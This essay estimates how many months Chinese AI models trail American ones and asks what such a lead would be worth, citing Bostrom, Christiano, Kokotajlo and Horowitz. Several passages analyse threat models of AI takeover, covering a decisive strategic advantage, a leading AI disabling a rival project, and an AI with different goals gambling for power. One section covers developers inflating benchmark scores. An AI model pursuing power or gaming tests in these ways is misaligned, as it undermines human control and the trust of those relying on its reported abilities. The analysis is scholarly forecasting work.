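A small gap in scores can represent a lag of many months if the test is too easy to separate the models. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged about 96 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 98. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, the same two models scored 44 and 78 per cent. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes an even easier test, in which seven models built a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully,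 so the main difference was the price. Fable 5 cost $48.99, Kimi K3 $11.91 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max $4.08. The Chinese models have caught up at building such a website, however far they lag on harder work.

By late November 2026 the American lead looked larger again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It forecasts that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, mainly because of tighter access to chips and stronger defences against copying.

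### Papers, downloads and distillation

Published science gives all developers a common starting point. Today's leading models build on a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers now reveal less, but a product launch can still show rivals what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which worked through a problem at length before answering, but kept its training details secret. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open-weight model of this kind, followed four months later, though it did not fully catch up. DeepSeek then published its method, which helped developers that were further behind.

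Open weights shorten the adoption lag to the time a download takes. El Financiero reports that the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase use Chinese models on local servers. Open weights do less to shorten China's catch-up time, because the best American models are closed and can't be downloaded there. They mainly help developers further behind, who can start from DeepSeek's or Moonshot's weights instead of training a model from scratch.

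A follower can get around closed weights by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. It sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. If the answers include the stronger model's reasoning, the follower's model can learn the steps as well as the result. Distillation is cheaper than finding out by trial and error how to get good answers, but the follower still needs a capable model to train and the chips to train it on. Distillation also cannot begin until the leader gives someone access to the stronger model.

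The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Tom's Hardware writes that distillation is widely thought to explain much of China's recent progress, but that several leading Chinese developers deny it. The accusation and the denials don't show how many months distillation might have saved.

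The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did worse on cyber attack than on general tests. A plausible reason is that American developers block many requests for help with hacking, so a follower would get few useful answers to copy. But GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber attack than overall. Either Z.ai gave the model these skills some other way, or the explanation is wrong.

American developers have made distillation harder. They hide most of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. If Chinese models now fall further behind, that would be only weak evidence that distillation had been important, because the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms at about the same time.

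Meta is the best example of how hiring can help a firm catch up. In April 2025 its Llama 4 Maverick scored about 14 points lower on Epoch AI's index than OpenAI's o3, released the same month. Meta then assembled a new team, which began working together that summer. Its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was only about three points behind the leader. Hiring does not fully explain this gain, because Meta also had far more money and chips than most followers. The staff also moved between firms within one country, and a Chinese firm may find it harder to recruit the same people.

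There is less evidence on theft. DW, the German broadcaster, mentions American accusations that Chinese firms have stolen intellectual property, but these do not show how much time any theft saved. The East German records suggest that stolen information is most useful to followers already close to the frontier, as the Chinese developers are. Stolen model parameters would be more useful than most blueprints, because the thief could run the model at once without learning how to train it.

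### Practising for the test

Developers can raise a model's scores on public benchmarks by training it on similar material. If followers do this more than leaders, the measured lag will be too short. *How far behind are open models*, an article on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Edwards and Emberson's estimate of four months, the actual lag would be nearly eight months.

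CAISI's results suggest the same. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, which would have put it at most two months behind. On PortBench, which Z.ai could not have practised, it scored 42 per cent, while the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60 per cent in CAISI's earlier evaluation. Chinese developers may be concentrating on widely reported tests because customers look at them, rather than cheating, and American developers have the same incentive. Artificial Analysis has responded by keeping more of its test material secret.

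Some errors make the lag look too long instead. Outsiders who want to keep a test private often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, which may be badly set up. According to the LessWrong article, this can inflate the gap. CAISI avoided much of this problem by running the models itself and checking that it could reproduce one of the developer's own results. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best out of open-weight models, so its figures probably understate their abilities slightly.

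Giving every model the same number of attempts can also overstate the practical gap. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10), about the same as a single attempt by the best models. The simulation had no defenders, however, and a real attacker may not get ten attempts because a failed one can alert them.

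### Models that nobody outside has used

The best model inside a company may be months ahead of the best one on sale. Suppose a leader finishes a model three months before releasing it, and a follower releases an equal model as soon as it is finished. If the release dates are four months apart, the follower is actually seven months behind. If both firms wait three months, the follower is four months behind, which matches the gap between release dates. Release dates therefore understate the lag only if leaders hold their models back for longer than followers do.

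This seems likely at present. Leading firms have safety and commercial reasons to delay a release, while a follower wants to show that it has caught up. Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. CAISI scored it at 57 per cent on the Chrome test, compared with 38 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in late May, and 21 per cent for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI nevertheless ranked GPT-5.5 Pro first in June, probably because it ranks only models with enough public test results. The public ranking is the relevant one for ordinary customers, but it understates the lead of anyone with access to the unreleased model, including Anthropic.

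### Chips for running the models

Running a benchmark takes only a few copies of a model, but using the model across an economy or an army may take many thousands. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a single copy fills 2.8 terabytes, the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Developers can compress a model to fit on fewer chips, but this usually lowers its quality.

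A country with a good model and few chips could therefore match a rival's scores without being able to use AI as much. As with fighters and drones, a country may have its first comparable system long before it can field as many. A chip shortage can also delay the next model. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Z.ai postponed releases after losing access to rented chips in other Asian countries. DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's chips, which remain scarce because of export controls on chipmaking machines.

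Usage figures don't yet show how serious this shortage is. VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc đang thu hẹp khoảng cách về AI với Mỹ* reports that on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 30 days, more than any other model. But anyone can run an open-weight model, so much of that work may have run on chips outside China, and the count excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

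### Has the lag shrunk since 2023?

Anthropic took 352 days to overtake GPT-4, the first open-weight model to do so took more than a year, and the first Chinese model took 14 months. By 2026 the lags were about seven weeks for a rival developer, four to six months for open-weight models, and six to eight months for Chinese models. Catch-up has clearly become faster since 2023, but much of the change may be a one-time effect. Many developers began serious work on large language models only after OpenAI had shown what they could do, so part of the first lag was time spent getting started.

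The trend since early 2025 is less clear. AISI found that open-weight models lagged by six to ten months in cyber capabilities in 2025, and by four to seven months in 2026. On general tests, Epoch AI's estimate of their average lag rose slightly, from three months for the period between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in its later figure. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the lag narrowed over two years to between four and eight months, a range that includes most of the other estimates.

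Some accounts exaggerate how much China's lag has shrunk. VietnamPlus quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as saying that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind. The measured lag was less than two years before the breakthrough and is more than three months now.

The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the gap may be widening, because American firms use their own models to develop the next ones faster. The best Chinese model was nine points behind on the Artificial Analysis scores in June 2026 and 18 points behind in November, but the two gaps are not comparable because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between. If Epoch AI's estimate for GLM 5.3 is right, China was six to seven months behind in the autumn of 2026, about the same as its average since 2023.

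## What a lead of some months in AI would be worth

In the autumn of 2026 the best Chinese models were six or seven months behind the best American ones. Such a short lead would have meant little in the races over battleships and fighters, because designing and building a single ship or aircraft took longer. Some writers think AI will be different, because progress could become so fast that a six-month lead would be like a lead of decades in the past. Others reply that rivals would speed up too. Armed forces also have to put a better model to use before it gives them any advantage, and that can take longer than the lead lasts.

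### Bostrom's six races

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it take over the world. His answer depends on the time separating the leader from its nearest rival and on the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from human-level intelligence to something far beyond it.

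To estimate the gap, he looks at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union:

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 |

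The 36 months for the fusion bomb fit the Soviet two-stage test of 1955 rather than the 1953 test in his table.

Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and there may never be one that is far ahead.

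In a takeoff of intermediate length, the leader may or may not gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. After nine months the leader's AI reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point from which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does. Three months later it is strongly superintelligent. The rival doesn't reach the crossover until three months after that, so the leader has time to disable the rival's project. In this example a six-month lead is decisive even though the two takeoffs overlap.

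The six races are weaker evidence than they look. The three short gaps all come from rocketry, and the Soviet Union used versions of the same rocket for its first intercontinental missile, satellite and astronaut, so these gaps are closer to one case than to three. The other three gaps average four years.

Bostrom also shares the common view that gaps have narrowed over the centuries. His main example is silk, which Chinese producers may have made from about 3000 BC and which nobody elsewhere made until about AD 300, when a Japanese expedition captured silkworm eggs and four young women who knew the craft. As with the chariot, part of that delay came from distance, so it is weak evidence about close rivals. But he doubts that gaps will disappear, because some projects will always have better staff or luckier ideas. A rival that has chosen the wrong approach may need many months to switch,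 even if it can watch everything the leader does.

He thinks mathematical discoveries may be a better comparison for AI than rockets, since such discoveries need no new factories. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, by the early 1970s. Academic researchers who didn't know about this work found the same ideas and published them in 1976 and 1978, closing a gap of several years.

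### Why small groups rarely pull ahead

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out an objection in a guest section of *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading guide to the book. He argues that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them widely than by keeping them to themselves. He adds that a small group with a better technology does less research than the rest of the world combined, so it falls behind unless its advantage is enormous.

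Christiano estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Even then, its output would be worth $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of the world economy in 2014. He thinks such a jump is conceivable but unlikely. He also expects that governments would confiscate a dominant firm's assets rather than let it seize theirs.

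This argument is convincing for small projects but gets weaker as they grow. A project with $100 billion to spend would need to become only 100 times as productive to reach the same output, and a government that controlled a large economy would need a far smaller increase. Christiano agreed in a later exchange that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would happen "over shorter and shorter timescales" if progress accelerated. His disagreement with Bostrom is therefore mainly about companies rather than the race between the United States and China.

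The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect many small steps instead of one big jump. KatjaGrace quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices, and that getting many details right mattered more. If so, no single secret would put a project far ahead, and rivals could find most of the details themselves or borrow them.

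Hanson's experience ended two decades before he wrote this. Today's leading models build on Google's 2017 design, and that choice of architecture seems to have mattered a great deal. But Google did not get a lasting lead from it, because it published the design and others spent years improving it. The episode is evidence against Hanson's view of how AI improves and for his view that the improvements are shared.

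### How many years six months could stand for

*The Free World Must Prevail*, in *Situational Awareness*, argues the opposite, that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tries to show that this could happen even if progress is as gradual as Christiano expects. He starts from Christiano's own description of the future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

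He argues that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, for example, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes from 30 years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. A state 30 years ahead of its contemporaries could therefore have conquered them. A lead of three years should be enough if progress becomes 10 times faster, and about four months if it becomes 100 times faster.

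Readers raised good objections to the 30-year figure. Kokotajlo supposes that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, could have taken over the world, but it would have arrived without the foreign suppliers of fuel and materials its army depended on. In Afghanistan, superior weapons won the United States its battles but did not secure what it wanted from the war. Its opponents fought mostly with weapons from the 1980s or earlier, and it quickly overthrew their government after invading in 2001, but they returned to power twenty years later.

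Even if 30 years is right, the speed-up has to be very large before six months would be enough:

| Speed of progress | What a six-month lead would be equivalent to |
|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | 5 years |
| 60 times as fast | 30 years |
| 100 times as fast | 50 years |

Kokotajlo equates a six-month lead with one of 15 to 150 years, but that would require progress to be 30 to 300 times as fast, which is more than he assumes.

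The first row is close to a scenario that Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes seriously, in which a century of progress happens in a decade. The paper lists jet aircraft, radar, stealth and the atomic bomb among the last century's products. At ten times the twentieth century's pace, six months would bring roughly as much progress as five years did then. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years, and in that time it could not stop Stalin from blockading Berlin. A tenfold speed-up would make a six-month lead important, but history gives little reason to think the lead would be decisive. There is no comparable case for a speed-up of 60 or 100 times.

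The same point can be put in terms of how fast AI itself improves. If some measure of capability doubles every D months, a leader who is L months ahead has an advantage of

2^(L/D)

times the rival's level. The table applies this to a lead of six months, which is roughly China's lag, and to one of seven weeks, which is typical between American firms.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage with a six-month lead | Advantage with a seven-week lead |
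|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 3.1 times |

The meaning of these multiples depends on the measure. For the length of task that a model can finish on its own, a 1.8-fold advantage might be the difference between a five-hour job and a nine-hour one, which is useful but would rarely decide a war. A 64-fold advantage would be the difference between a five-hour job and a 320-hour one, or two months of full-time work, and a rival might have no good substitute for that. Nobody knows how either advantage would affect fighting power.

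### Would rivals speed up too?

Both tables assume that the rival stays six months behind while everything gets faster. Kokotajlo later decided he had been wrong to assume this. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose the leader knows 60 useful things that its rival does not, and both learn 10 new things a month, so the rival is six months behind. Then suppose public research speeds up until both learn 100 new things a month. The leader still knows 60 more things, but the rival can learn that many in 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would have to build up 600 secret things that the rival does not know.

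Kokotajlo compares the two projects to cars speeding up on a motorway slip road. If one car enters three seconds after the other and both accelerate in the same way, the distance between them grows but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, representing discoveries that everyone can use, the distance grows only a little and the gap in time shrinks.

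The outcome therefore depends on where the acceleration comes from. Suppose that a rival starts six months behind and that the time in which capability doubles falls from seven months to one:

| Who speeds up, and how | Rival's lag | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both, through shared discoveries | 26 days | 1.8 times |
| Both, each through its own AI | 6 months | 64 times |
| Only the leader, for six months | 42 months at the rival's old pace | 64 times and growing |

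If discoveries are shared, catch-up time shrinks in exact proportion as progress speeds up, so a lead is worth no more than before. Anyone who expects leads in AI to become both very short and very valuable has to explain why the shorter catch-up time would not cancel out the faster progress.

They might not cancel out if AI does much of the research on AI. A developer's best internal model helps its own researchers first, and a rival gets the same help only when it has an equally good model. This is the middle row of the table. It could take some time to matter, as one of Bostrom's illustrations shows. He writes the speed at which a system improves as

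rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

where optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In the illustration, people's efforts alone would double the AI's capability every 18 months. At the crossover the AI contributes as much as they do, and the next doubling takes only 7.5 months. Later doublings are faster still, until the model breaks down after 18 months by predicting infinite capability.

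If a rival follows the same curve six months behind, the leader is 1.7 times ahead six months after its crossover, 2.3 times ahead after a year, and about eight times ahead after 17 months. For most of that period, the rival would have a fair chance of catching up by stealing a model or buying more chips. Nearly all of the leader's advantage comes in the last few weeks. Bostrom offers the curve only as an illustration, and real progress would slow when it hit limits on chips, electricity or experiments.

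The measured lags can't show whether this feedback is already helping American firms pull away from Chinese ones, as the Council on Foreign Relations suspects. One would expect the Chinese lag to stay about the same if AI were contributing little to research, but also if developers in both countries were getting faster with the help of their own models. In the second case, the difference in capability would grow even though the lag in months did not. A better test would be whether the leaders' rate of progress rises, and whether the followers' rate rises at the same time or only months later.

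Some parts of catching up may not get faster. Kokotajlo argues that leaks and spying would increase much less than the pace of research, because they depend on people and institutions. A rival also has to train its model after learning how, which takes a long time with too few chips, even if its ideas are good. Both points suggest that lags would shrink by less than progress accelerates, unless the rival stole the leader's model. In his review, Kokotajlo did not return to his original view. He thought a company might still gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 per cent of the research that mattered, but admitted he was confused about how to reconcile his model with history.

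*Decisive Economic Advantage* summarises a simulation study of whether an initial lead in AI would grow or fade. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, which compete in AI capabilities, AI adoption and computing infrastructure. The author ran it with 4,000 combinations of assumptions. The leader's income became 100 times the follower's, with the gap still widening, in 40 to 60 per cent of the runs, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how easily capital could move.

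Those percentages depend on which assumptions the author chose to include, so they are not probabilities. The breakdown is more informative. Of the runs that ended in dominance, 96 per cent involved AI that sped up its own improvement. The leader achieved dominance without it in only 82 of the 4,000 runs, almost always by spending its profits on more computing power than the follower could afford. The result therefore depends mostly on whether AI will speed up AI research, and by how much, which the model leaves open.

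The simulated leads also took a median of about 10 years to become decisive when AI improved itself and 14.5 years when it did not, although a few runs took only three. Followers did better by responding early and mildly than by responding late and forcefully. Once the leader's income was five times the follower's, trying to cut off the leader's progress and computing power still prevented dominance in over 90 per cent of cases without self-improvement, but in only 12 per cent of cases with it. The model leaves out allies, third countries and war, so it can't show what a follower would do if it believed it was about to lose for good.

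### From a better model to a stronger army

Michael Horowitz applied his theory of military innovation, which centres on money and organisation, to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018). He compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which improved many weapons without being weapons themselves. If the comparison holds, how long a lead lasts depends partly on whether the important military uses are developed from civilian ones.

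If the important military uses of AI have civilian counterparts, Horowitz expects AI to spread quickly and give little advantage to the first country that has it. Companies in many countries have commercial reasons to copy one another, and armed forces can buy from them. Once several armies have software of similar quality, they will compete on quantity, for example by fielding larger swarms of drones. If the important uses are purely military, he expects larger and longer leads. His example is software that coordinates a whole battle faster than people can, which has no obvious civilian counterpart. Armies also have to protect their systems against jamming, hacking and deliberate deception, which an ordinary commercial product may not withstand.

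Events since 2018 support both halves of this. Open-weight models have spread even faster than he predicted, since any army can download one. He also expected running a finished model to take much less computing power than training it. That is still true of a single copy, but a shortage of chips can keep an army from running as many copies as it wants.

Horowitz writes mostly about narrow systems built for single tasks and only briefly about general AI. He thinks one country is unlikely to get far enough ahead in general AI to secure its position before others catch up. He doesn't argue this at length, and he doesn't consider AI that speeds up its own development.

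He mainly argues that organisations often waste a technical lead. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals valued it mainly for planes to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used the carrier as a floating airfield and overtook the British. Similarly, every European army had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them well.

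The American armed forces show the same tendency with uncrewed aircraft. The navy had tested the X-47B, a drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it by itself. Instead of developing it into a stealthy attack aircraft, the navy chose a drone that refuels crewed planes. Project Maven, which uses AI to search drone video, met less resistance because it threatened nobody's career and did not change how the armed forces were organized. By Horowitz's reasoning, AI that helps staff officers should spread through an army much sooner than AI that replaces pilots.

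The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries have gained more from spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries, which can take decades, than from inventing them. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could put new machine tools to use. If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in the best model will matter less than how many firms and military units have people who can work with it. AI might spread faster than machine tools did, since a new version of a model can replace the old one overnight. But users first have to reorganise their work around the technology, which is the slow part in Ding's account.

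The delay in fielding can be added to the lag between models:

military lead = model lead + rival's fielding time − leader's fielding time

Suppose American developers are seven months ahead. If the American armed forces take a year to approve and install a new model and China's take four months, China will field comparable AI one month before the United States does (7 + 4 − 12 = −1). If both take one month, the United States keeps its seven-month lead.

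American policy now aims at the second case. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed his department to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Meeting that target would only make a model available to staff, and changing how units plan, train and fight to make use of it would take longer.

A short lead is probably worth most in cyber attack, because an attacker needs no new weapons or factories. In the British and American institutes' browser tests, the best American models were far ahead of China's Kimi K3. A state with such models could spend months breaking into a rival's systems, or finding and repairing the flaws in its own, before the rival had an equivalent. The advantage would shrink as the rival repaired its software, which it could do with a weaker model if someone else had published the flaws.

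A leader may also choose not to use its advantage. Bostrom thinks the United States may have been able to gain a decisive military advantage during its nuclear monopoly and for some time afterwards. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching a first strike to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The US government instead proposed in 1946 to hand nuclear technology to an international agency, but Stalin rejected the plan because the United States and its allies could outvote him. It is also doubtful that a strike would have worked, because the United States had few bombs and the Soviet Union had already survived losing a great deal of territory and industry in 1941 and 1942.

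Bostrom warns that an AI in the same position might be less restrained than people are. Governments rarely risk everything for a small chance of gaining much more, but an AI with different goals might accept such a gamble. He also expects that a powerful state might try to destroy a foreign project it could not obtain by theft or bribery, especially if the other country could not deter an attack. If a rival believes a six-month lead will soon become permanent, the leader may be in the most danger before it has gained anything from being ahead.
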